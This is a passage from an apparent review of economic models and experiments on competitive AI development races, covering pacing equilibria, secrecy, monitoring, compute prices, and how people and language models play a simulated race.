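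Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain. If it moved at 90 percent of the developers' top speed instead of half, the boundaries in the example would fall to 1 and 2 percent a year, because developers would give up less growth by pacing. But if danger rises gradually from zero above the threshold, faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety research almost keeps up.

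Cooperation between companies can still be risky. If profits grow quickly enough, two developers can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Each holds back while the other crosses the threshold, which exposes everyone to danger that pacing would have avoided.

### Hidden internal models

Fudenberg and Koh account for the gap between internal and released models by supposing that a new model becomes public after a fixed lag L. If one developer secretly races while the other paces, it builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before the other can respond. The other may then race as well, but it can no longer catch up.

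So a longer deployment lag makes cheating on a shared pace more profitable. The table gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium in the same example, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula.

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest deployment lag compatible with pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 5.5% | 5 months |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
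| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | Any lag |

Secrecy matters most near the lower boundary, where developers only slightly prefer pacing to racing. At 5.5 percent, keeping new models secret for six months instead of four would make pacing collapse, but at 9 percent it would make no difference. Racing together remains an equilibrium no matter how long models stay secret, so keeping that period short makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

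Fudenberg and Koh conclude that developers could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through outside evaluators who work inside each company. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes also giving competitors access to the internal models. One reason it gives is an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, which it attributes to a research model that OpenAI was using only internally. This points to a weakness in the deployment-lag model, in which an AI system poses no danger until its developer releases it. If internal systems can also cause disasters, secret racing is more dangerous than the deployment-lag model implies, but also less attractive to the developer doing it.

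The time available to detect cheating may also shrink during a pause, so a monitoring system that is fast enough at the start could be too slow by the end. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies two countries that stop advancing their capabilities while their stock of computing power keeps growing. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it secretly resumed development at the start of the pause. If it resumed two years later, it would need less than six months, even though the gap in capability had not changed.

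### What the two models leave out

Both models assume two companies with equal resources and the same opportunities, but real developers differ. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that its effect on the risk of disaster reverses once the market passes a critical size. The results on detection lags and trust may not carry over to five or more developers, each of which would have to worry about the least trustworthy of the others.

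Fudenberg and Koh's model assumes that companies care about disaster only because it ends their profits. If they also cared about what happened to everyone else, they would pace at lower levels of danger. The assumption matters most when the hazard rate is low. At 4 percent a year, racing is the better choice for both companies in the example, but it carries a 33 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Monitoring cannot help in that case because neither company wants to slow down.

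Companies that do not know exactly how dangerous each step is may hold back for a different reason. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a company may delay deployment to learn from a rival's experience. Outsiders would find this delay hard to tell apart from a willingness to cooperate, but it would end as soon as the company had learned enough.

*Racing to Ruin* depends heavily on the assumption that danger disappears once development stops. In an extension, Fudenberg and Koh instead keep the hazard rate at its level when the last developer stopped. Stopping then only prevents the danger from growing, so developers have less reason to stop. The ceiling is now the point where the growth in profit falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is how fast the hazard rate is rising. In the example with γ at 1, this ratio never exceeds 0.4, while the growth in profit is 0.8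 when the two developers are level. The ceiling therefore disappears, and developers in the model may never stop, even with perfect monitoring.

### What a developer needs to know about its rival

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that danger can rise when developers learn one another's capabilities, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder. These results are compatible because developers use the information differently in the two models. In the older model, a developer uses it to judge how much it has to skimp on safety, and its rivals cannot respond to that choice. In the newer model, a developer learns whether its rival has abandoned restraint and can respond by racing, which gives the rival a reason to keep holding back.

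Which result applies probably depends on how often developers can revise their plans. The older model roughly fits a developer that is about to start its last training run before a decisive breakthrough. The newer one is a better fit if the developer expects to compete over several more generations of AI systems and can speed up when a rival does. Publishing capabilities early in a race may therefore help developers settle on a common pace, while publishing them just before the end could lead rivals to speed up sharply.

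Sharing capabilities has a different effect from revealing who has them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan considers an idealised form of open source in which every developer publishes its findings immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so speeding up adds to the danger without improving a developer's position, and all of them slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. A developer that only learns how far its rival has got can still gain or lose a lead.

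News about a rival's current speed is more useful for restraint than news about its position, because a developer can't reward a slowdown or respond to an acceleration without knowing about it. But the example with 75 percent trust shows that even news about speed can backfire if it arrives fast enough to make waiting for the rival to slow down attractive, but too slowly to make slowing down first worthwhile.

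Watching a rival's speed also doesn't reveal what it will do next. A developer that has not yet stopped may be waiting for others to go first, or it may be unwilling to stop whatever others do. These two kinds of developer look the same until someone stops. Evidence about a rival's willingness to stop has to come from other sources, such as its past conduct or commitments that would be damaging to break.

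Finally, developers need to know how dangerous their rivals think the technology is. In the example of adjustable speeds, a developer that put the hazard rate at 4 percent would race even if it were sure its rival would pace. Sharing evidence of danger could change its mind, unless the evidence also suggests a breakthrough.

Ding's numerical example separates the two effects. Before any warning, the rival expects to lose 1.4, in arbitrary units, by speeding up. If it learned only that the hazard was real, its expected loss would grow to 3.8. But once it also allows for the chance of a breakthrough, it expects to gain 1 by speeding up, assuming that developers report every hazard they find.

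A rival may also doubt the evidence. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* describes two developers that each have a private warning system and decide what to disclose. A developer that shares only the most alarming evidence can damage the other's trust in everything it shares. For fear of losing their position, both may demand so much proof of danger that even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action.

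These distinctions affect what a monitoring arrangement should report. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden capabilities, a developer's response depends only on whether its rival has kept to the agreed pace, not on what the rival's models can do. Outside evaluators would need detailed access to check this, but they could tell competitors only whether the rival had kept to the pace. They could also confirm that a hazard exists without naming the developer that found it, though with only a few developers at the frontier, the others might guess.

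## How much faster do rivals go than they would under a common rule?

Monitoring can hold developers to a common pace only if they prefer it to racing. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan estimates how slow that pace would be. Three identical developers that each choose their own speed get through the most dangerous stretch of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule set one speed for all three, the speed best for them would get them through in 69 months, with about a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

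Gan assumed the 18 months and the 75 percent, so only the 69 months and the 6 percent are results of the model.

### Compute, knowledge and danger

The takeoff period begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every cognitive task. Each developer devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety research, chooses a constant share for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

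Compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research on their successors. At a research share of 50 percent, developers need about 15 months to get halfway up Gan's capability scale and only three more to finish. If x is the research share in percent, the takeoff period lasts T months, where

2<sup>T/12</sup> = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

Halving the share to 25 percent adds only about four months, partly because a slower developer reaches each later stage with more compute. The common rule sets the share at just 0.06 percent, but compute grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share is more than all the compute a developer had at the start. This relies on the strong assumption that compute could keep doubling at this rate for nearly six years.

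Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. In the baseline, a year of this research cuts all later hazard by almost two-thirds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) distinguishes two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from models already in use and builds up for as long as they run. Step hazard comes from training a more capable model, which may behave in unexpected ways, and it depends on how far capability advances rather than how fast.

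Delay therefore lets developers know more about safety when they take each step, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer. At racing speed, one more month of delay saves nearly 11 percent through extra knowledge and loses a little under 3 percent through longer exposure. A saving of 1 percent means that the chance of avoiding catastrophe rises by about a hundredth of its value. The net saving, which Gan calls the value of a month, is 8.3 percent. It shrinks as developers slow down, because the knowledge they have already gained leaves less danger to remove.

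### Why each developer goes too fast

Each developer tries to maximise

e<sup>−H</sup> × e<sup>−rT</sup> × (B + pΠ)

The first factor is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, where H is the total hazard from all the developers' models. The discount rate r is 0.25 percent a month. B is the value of the developer's business, Π is a commercial prize worth three times B, and p is the developer's chance of winning it. If three developers are level, each has a one-in-three chance. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time.

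Suppose the three developers are level and one considers finishing a month later. Discounting would reduce its payoff by 0.25 percent. Its chance of winning would also fall by about 1.7 percentage points, which would lower its expected payoff of 2B by 0.05B, or 2.5 percent. The total loss would be 2.75 percent. The delay would make its own models less dangerous, but they account for only a third of the total hazard, so it would gain only a third of the value of a month. It will accept the delay only if the full value of a month is at least 3 × 2.75 = 8.25 percent.

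Under a common rule, all three developers finish a month later. Each keeps the same chance of winning the prize and gains the full value of the month, so the delay is worthwhile if that value is above 0.25 percent. The threshold for a racing developer is 33 times as high.

The common rule in this comparison maximises the developers' combined payoff. That payoff excludes what customers gain from better models and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe, so the pace under the rule is not necessarily the best for society.

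### The contest and the neglected risk

Racing developers hurry because they compete for the prize and because each neglects the risk it puts on the others. The table shows what happens when Gan removes one or both of these causes. The 37 months in the second row follow from the formula above.

| Forces at work | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and neglected risk | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
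| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Neglected risk only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest and making each developer count all the hazard it creates would together lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent, a drop of 69 percentage points. The share of this drop that we attribute to the contest depends on which change we make first. If we remove the contest first, the chance falls to 12 percent, so the contest appears to explain 63 points, or 91 percent of the drop. If we first make each developer count all the hazard it creates, the chance falls to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, which is only 39 percent of the drop. The average over the two orders is about 65 percent.

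The order matters because the two forces multiply. A developer that counts only a third of its hazard needs three times as much safety benefit to justify any given loss, including lost ground in the contest. The threshold for delay is 8.25 percent with both forces, 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent without the contest, and 2.75 percent without the neglected risk. Removing either force lowers the threshold substantially, so the 91 percent figure, taken alone, overstates the contest's importance.

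A smaller prize would still help a great deal. If Π were equal to B instead of three times as large, racing developers would put 8.4 percent of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49 percent. A credible pledge to give away two-thirds of the prize, like the one Bova and colleagues studied, could reduce it by that much.

### Where the numbers come from

Four of Gan's inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The group supposed that there would be three frontier companies, that a full-speed takeoff would last 1.5 years and carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that a cap on risk enforced by outside assessors could reduce that chance to about 40 percent. It offered these numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain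 about how fast takeoff would be and how hard it would be to make AI safe.

Gan assumes that the 40 percent results from a 12-month pause in compute growth, and works out from this how productive safety research must be. Gan also assumes the 50 percent research share, and makes the contest exactly strong enough for racing developers to choose it. The model therefore can't show that a contest drives real developers, only that if they devote half their compute to research in a situation this dangerous, impatience and neglected risk are not enough to explain that choice.

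If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average instead of 65 percent. The calibration fails if the chance at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because the value of a month at a 50 percent research share is then less than 0.75 percent, and developers would go faster than that share implies even with no prize to win. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, according to Gan, although a comparable figure for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

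The calibration also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. Each month at a dangerous level of capability then carries more risk, so delay reduces the risk by less. With a 9-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals put 50 percent of their compute into research would do better by almost stopping or by going as fast as it could than by matching them, so no strength of contest makes all developers settle on 50 percent. This limitation is serious because the AI Futures Project's own model gives median forecasts of 9 to 18 months. If Gan keeps the contest at its baseline strength instead, developers facing a 9- or 12-month takeoff put everything except the 5 percent safety share into research. The other two failures occur when a year's pause would leave the chance of catastrophe above about 49 percent, and when state hazard makes up more than about 79 percent of the danger.

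The productivity of safety research matters most, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured it. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

The 69 months also depend on the kind of rule. Suppose a common research share could delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, roughly the time the AI Futures Project thinks China would need to catch up with a halted American frontier. The best share would then be 7.7 percent, with a 47 percent chance of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a single developer that instead spends those 12 months devoting all its compute to safety, then follows the original 18-month path. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half. If the rest also goes to safety, the chance of catastrophe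 is 8 percent, even with safety research less productive than in the baseline. However, customers would get nothing for 30 months.

### Partial remedies

Publishing all capability findings immediately would remove both forces. No developer could gain a lead, and each would face the same trade-off as the group. When all three work from one shared frontier, a developer that speeds up brings forward everyone's arrival and adds to everyone's danger in the same proportion. In Gan's model, average research then falls to 0.06 percent, the same as under the common rule. But if developers publish late or keep some research private, part of the contest returns. Published findings also reach foreign rivals.

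The AI Futures Project proposes a more limited use of publication. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research, perhaps 5 percent at first and 25 percent later, and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

A compulsory safety share reduces the risk of catastrophe less if developers can still race with the rest of their resources. When Gan raises the share from 5 to 25 percent, racing developers increase their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. Gan's formulas imply that it would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept their research share at 50 percent. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance would be 4 percent.

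Gan probably overstates how much developers would offset a safety requirement by doing more research. Developers that put 25 percent of their compute into safety and 75 percent into research have none left for customers, but they lose no revenue in the model because it leaves out revenue during takeoff. The AI Futures Project's proposal limits this shift to research by also reserving 70 percent of compute for customers, which leaves only 5 percent for capability research.

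Restraint by one developer achieves even less. If one of the three slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is 27 percent of the one a common rule would bring.

When one developer slows down, each rival has a better chance of winning the prize. The rival then has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages it to slow down too. But its chance is also closer to even, where a further lead is worth most, which encourages it to speed up. If the developers start level, the first effect is stronger when the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each developer's business, where N is the number of developers. With two developers, the rival always slows down. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times each business, and with five,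 only if it is worth more than 15 times. If it is worth less, a small slowdown by one developer makes the others speed up.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about one-sided restraint. In their model, companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If one company can credibly commit to more safety and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can benefit, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work. Both their model and Gan's require a binding commitment. In Gan's model, a pledge by all developers to go at the common pace would fail because each would gain by speeding up. Gan predicts that the White House accord will not slow the race either, since it lets each company choose its speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies can sometimes keep to a safe pace without any rule, but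 companies in their model can respond to a breach, whereas those in Gan's choose a research share only once.

### More competitors

In Gan's model, two racing developers put 11 percent of their compute into research, finish in 28 months and face a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four or five developers put all the compute they can into research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. A single developer would choose the same pace as the common rule, because it would have no rival to beat and would bear all the hazard it created.

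In this comparison, each new developer brings its own compute, but Gan divides the hazard so that the total at any common speed stays the same. If each new developer instead adds as much hazard as the existing ones, incumbents no longer count a smaller part of their own hazard when another developer enters. The pressure from the contest then peaks at three developers, because with more than three, each has a smaller chance of the prize. Developers do not necessarily race harder as their number grows, but total risk still rises as the number goes from one to five in every case Gan calculated.

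Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach the same conclusion while holding the industry's total resources constant. That assumption may fit a period of scarce chips and power better than Gan's, since a newcomer would then have to take compute from someone else. The agreement between the two models makes the conclusion more credible, but both assume that developers benefit from coming first and that a catastrophe would harm everyone.

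Under different assumptions, competition can instead delay release. In a model by Choi and colleagues, two companies can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe, so each can learn from the other's experience. When the product is fairly likely to be safe, competition makes them release it too early. When the risk is higher, each waits for the other to try first, and they release it later than would be best for their joint profits. When the risk is higher still, neither releases it early, whether they compete or not. The companies can't learn from each other in this way if the first failure is irreversible.

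*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies harms such as toxic output and misinformation. Competition among companies that build products on a shared language model generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The model's supplier, whose position is closer to a frontier developer's, may still invest too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making the model safer.

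### The price of compute

More expensive compute would slow developers down, but it would also make safety research more expensive. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study which effect is stronger. Each of two developers buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance p and the odds s of avoiding disaster are

p = B × X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup> and s = A × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> / p<sup>θ</sup>

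where X<sub>p</sub> and X<sub>s</sub> are the amounts of compute spent on each, A and B are constants, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If the developers are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β.

Suppose α and β are both one half, so the critical value of θ is 1. If θ is 2, a developer that quadruples its compute for both purposes halves its odds of avoiding disaster, so cheap compute is dangerous. If θ is one half, the same increase improves the odds by about 40 percent, so expensive compute is more dangerous than cheap compute. Shortages of chips and power therefore make the race safer only if safety gets harder fast enough as models improve.

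Subsidies are just as hard to judge. A cloud company or government could offer one developer cheaper compute. If the discount is large enough, the other developer cannot compete, and the favoured one is free to be very safe. A small discount may do harm by intensifying the race. Helping the more safety-conscious developer can also backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. When one developer simply fears disaster more than the other, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one. That developer then feels less pressure to race, and the more worried one will not sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

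Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically at many combinations of values but did not prove them. Their analysis covers two developers, so it does not show how the effect of compute prices changes with the number of competitors. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of extra resources depends on that number. UChicago Harris explains that when there are few companies, extra resources can make the race safer by letting each one work on safety as well as speed. Dziuda, one of the three economists, therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

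## How do people and language models behave in race experiments?

Models of the race assume that developers work out their best strategy exactly. Experiments can test how people behave when they have to judge for themselves, although the stakes are usually a few pounds, far less than a developer has at risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and had each person run a company in a simulated technology race.

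### The rules of the race

In every round, the two players simultaneously choose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move advances a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Each player earns 1 point that round if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe. If only one plays unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points. If the players are tied, each gets 50.

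A winner who played unsafe risks a setback that wipes out everything they earned in the race. The risk equals a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner played unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who played unsafe in six rounds out of nine has a 40 percent chance of losing everything. Losers face no such risk, no matter how often they played unsafe.

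Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 10, 60 or 90 percent for different groups. The table uses their formulas to give a player's expected points if both players choose one kind of move and stick to it.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
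| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

With a maximum of 10 percent, unsafe play is better whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn slightly more than two safe ones. The games in the other two rows are stag hunts. When the maximum is 60 percent, a player should play safe only if they are at least 68 percent confident that the rival will too, but when it is 90 percent, 3 percent confidence is enough.

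Players can also change their moves as they go, which makes it hard to keep playing safe. Someone who plays unsafe once in nine rounds against an always-safe rival wins by half a step. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research, and 340 finished. They received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5. The 100-point prize was worth £2. After every round, each player saw both players' moves, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

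From the second round on, participants played unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a winner who played unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything. Before collecting any data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but they found no difference. Participants also chose among six gambles before the race, and the appetite for risk this measured did not predict how they played.

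The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it contained a different mix of people. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group. After adjustment for nationality and other characteristics, the difference between 64 and 56 percent is no longer statistically significant. So the experiment provides little evidence that people responded to the size of the risk.

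They responded more clearly to their rivals. In one regression, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe move in the next round by about 2.4, enough to raise a 45 percent chance to 66 percent. But some pairs may have contained two reckless players. A regression that allows for such differences between pairs gives an estimate that is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

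The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had played safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to play unsafe, as expected if laggards race to catch up. This result is only just significant in one regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression that does not split the cases by the players' previous moves, participants who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. Position is also hard to separate from past behaviour, because players get ahead by playing unsafe.

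Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of position and of the rival's last move only after their original hypotheses had failed, so both effects need testing on new participants. Also, no participant developed the technology alone, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play came from competition and how much came from the higher earnings that unsafe moves brought in every round.

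### A disaster that strikes only the winner

A setback in this race harms only the player who took the risk. The experiment therefore doesn't test how people behave under a shared hazard, where each player can neglect the danger they create for the others, as developers do in Gan's model.

Players can also avoid a private setback in a way that they could not avoid a shared hazard. Suppose that the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays unsafe. A player who plays safe in the first round and unsafe after that stays half a step behind, never wins and never faces the setback. That player can expect 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 from playing unsafe throughout. A company that stayed half a step behind a reckless rival would not be protected in this way if the rival's AI caused a catastrophe.

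If the hazard were shared, people might take more risks because others would bear part of the harm, or they might work harder to reach mutual restraint because a rival's recklessness would then harm them too. We cannot tell from the experiment which effect would be stronger.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the two-player race with seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model played against copies of itself. Five were small, inexpensive models, and the other two were Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

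The table shows how often people and five of the models played unsafe at each maximum risk. The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict a player's next move from five facts about the race. The last column shows how heavily that model relied on the rival's last move.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk | Reliance on the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% | 48% |
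| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% | 7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% | 34% |

GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did next, was little help in predicting the model's choices. Claude Opus 5 played unsafe in 33 percent of the first five rounds on average, but it did so almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose choices depended on the rival's last move as heavily as people's did, but it played unsafe in 22 percent of those rounds, less than half as often as people.

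People also differed from one another far more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of every race into eleven common patterns, and people's races appeared in all eleven. Three cautious patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's races, and two patterns that began with both players playing safe covered all of Claude Opus 5's. A simulation that used one model for every company would therefore leave out much of the difference between players that makes real races hard to predict.

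Instructions affected the models much more than temperament affected people. Changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious of six to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, average unsafe play stayed between 49 and 62 percent regardless of which of the six gambles they had chosen. Researchers who simulate the AI race with language models may therefore be measuring mostly the effect of how they described the players.

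A model can also play without understanding the game. The researchers tested the comprehension of Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model that was not one of the seven. It was right 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent of the time when working out how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent when calculating expected payoffs. More capable models would probably do much better, but the researchers did not give them this test.

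Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. We can't attribute the differences between group sizes to the number of competitors alone, because the payoffs also changed. Players divide a fixed sum in each round, and each safe move subtracts 1 point from the player's share, so two safe players earn 1 point each per round, whereas five each lose 0.2.

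With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano played unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent of the time) than when it was leading (20 percent), which is the pattern Fernández Domingos and Han had looked for in people. With the most daring descriptions, it played unsafe more often when it was leading (63 percent) than when it was last (50 percent). The researchers think the order reversed because a player that often chooses unsafe moves tends to end up in the lead. The same problem affects the human data.

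Language models may still be useful for finding mistakes in an experiment's design before researchers pay people to take part. Their choices are poor evidence of what people would do, and a model could be most misleading when its average happens to match people's.

### Coordination with and without common knowledge

Players in these races could all see what the others had done, so the results don't show what happens when players are unsure what their rivals know. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker (2014) varied what players knew about each other's knowledge. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

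Participants took the part of a butcher or a baker. The baker could earn a modest, certain profit from dinner rolls, or a larger one from hot dog buns if the butcher made hot dogs. Working together paid only when the price of hot dogs was high, and the experiments varied how the two learned the price:

- With private knowledge, a messenger told one player the price, and that player did not know whether the other had heard it.
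- With shared knowledge, a player knew that the other had heard the price too. In one version the other player did not know this, and in another there was one further level of knowledge about knowledge.
- With common knowledge, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15 percent of people tried to work together with private knowledge, 50 percent with shared knowledge and 85 percent with common knowledge. Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives slightly different figures of about 10 percent, just under half and about 90 percent. The private-knowledge figure stayed much the same when the researchers varied the payoffs and the number of players.

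Perfectly rational players who expected each other to be rational would have worked alone unless they had common knowledge. Half of the people with shared knowledge chose to work together anyway, which supports Rubinstein's suspicion that real players would cooperate after a few confirmations. But in the stag hunt between A and B, a developer needs to be two-thirds sure that its rival will pause. If the rival behaved like these participants, the developer should pause after a public announcement but not after a private exchange of messages.

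People seem to grasp what a public event implies without thinking through the whole chain of beliefs about beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, gave participants short stories about two characters. When both characters had watched an event together, participants were 88 percent confident that the characters knew about it, and still 73 percent confident about beliefs with six layers, such as "she knows that he knows that she knows". Asked separately, 63 percent of participants thought that beliefs of any depth were justified, but 23 percent thought so even when one character had learned of the event without the other's knowledge. If executives make the same mistake, they may leave a private conversation believing that they share an understanding when they don't. However, the study measured judgements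 about stories, and participants' pay didn't depend on their answers.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The butcher and the baker risk only a lost profit, but in other experiments a whole group suffers if its members do too little. In *Common Knowledge Promotes Cooperation in the Threshold Public Goods Game*, a group had to reach a minimum total contribution, the threshold. Across two studies with 4,111 participants, people were more likely to contribute when the threshold was common knowledge than when they knew it only privately.

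In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied what happens when nobody knows the threshold for preventing a disaster. They put students into groups of ten and let each student give up money to help prevent a disaster that would cost every member €15. Some groups knew they needed 150 units of contributions. Others knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely. Most groups that knew the threshold reached it, but cooperation collapsed in the groups that did not. Uncertainty about the size of the loss reduced cooperation much less.

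A simple calculation shows why the two kinds of uncertainty differ. Suppose that one more unit costs a student €1. If the threshold is 150 and the others have given 149, that unit saves the student €15. If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each unit in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the student who pays for it and €1.50 to the group. Each student therefore does better by holding back, although all ten would gain if everyone gave more. Uncertainty about the threshold turns something like a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

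The students could propose targets and make pledges before they contributed, but neither was binding. The proposals and pledges did not prevent the collapse in the groups that didn't know the threshold. A developer's public promise of restraint might be just as ineffective if nobody knows how much restraint would be enough.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range and found that behaviour changed sharply at a certain width instead of improving steadily as the range narrowed. In the calculation above, a range of R units makes each unit worth €15/R to the student who gives it, so giving pays only if the range is narrower than 15 units. Narrowing it from 100 units to 50 would double the benefit to €0.30, still far less than the cost.

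This is a problem for the idea that developers could race up to the edge of safety and then hold a common pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both companies know exactly which level of capability is dangerous. Real developers have only rough estimates, and research to improve them may do little for cooperation until they are quite precise. Developers could instead agree on a limit, such as a maximum amount of compute. But crossing that limit would not itself cause a disaster, so they would need a penalty to deter it.

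### From participants to companies

We can't use these experiments to estimate how often a frontier developer would cut corners. Participants risked only a bonus of a few pounds, while an executive could lose a company and, in the worst case, cause many deaths. Participants also had at most two minutes for each decision, whereas executives have months, as well as advisers, boards and investors who may disagree with them.

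Differences between experimental conditions are more likely to carry over to companies than the exact percentages. Common knowledge helped the butcher and the baker because each needed to predict what the other would do, and large companies have the same problem. But a company with billions of dollars at stake might demand more certainty than a participant did, so even a public announcement might persuade fewer than 85 percent of companies. Barrett and Dannenberg's result also rests on an incentive that is not specific to students. Companies would have the same incentive if each gained little from its own restraint and could not make a rival's restraint depend on it.

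The race experiment is harder to interpret. Its players had the instant monitoring that Fudenberg and Koh show can support restraint, and they still chose the unsafe option more than half the time. But they could not talk, make binding promises or stop the race, and after the fifth round every round had a one in five chance of being the last. Players therefore had little time to reward a rival's caution. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that future experiments add monitoring, commitments and coordinated slowdowns. To resemble frontier developers' situation, such an experiment would also need a disaster that strikes every player. Some players would need to learn publicly, and others privately, that a rival is willing to slow down.

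## What changed when developers said publicly that they wanted to slow down?

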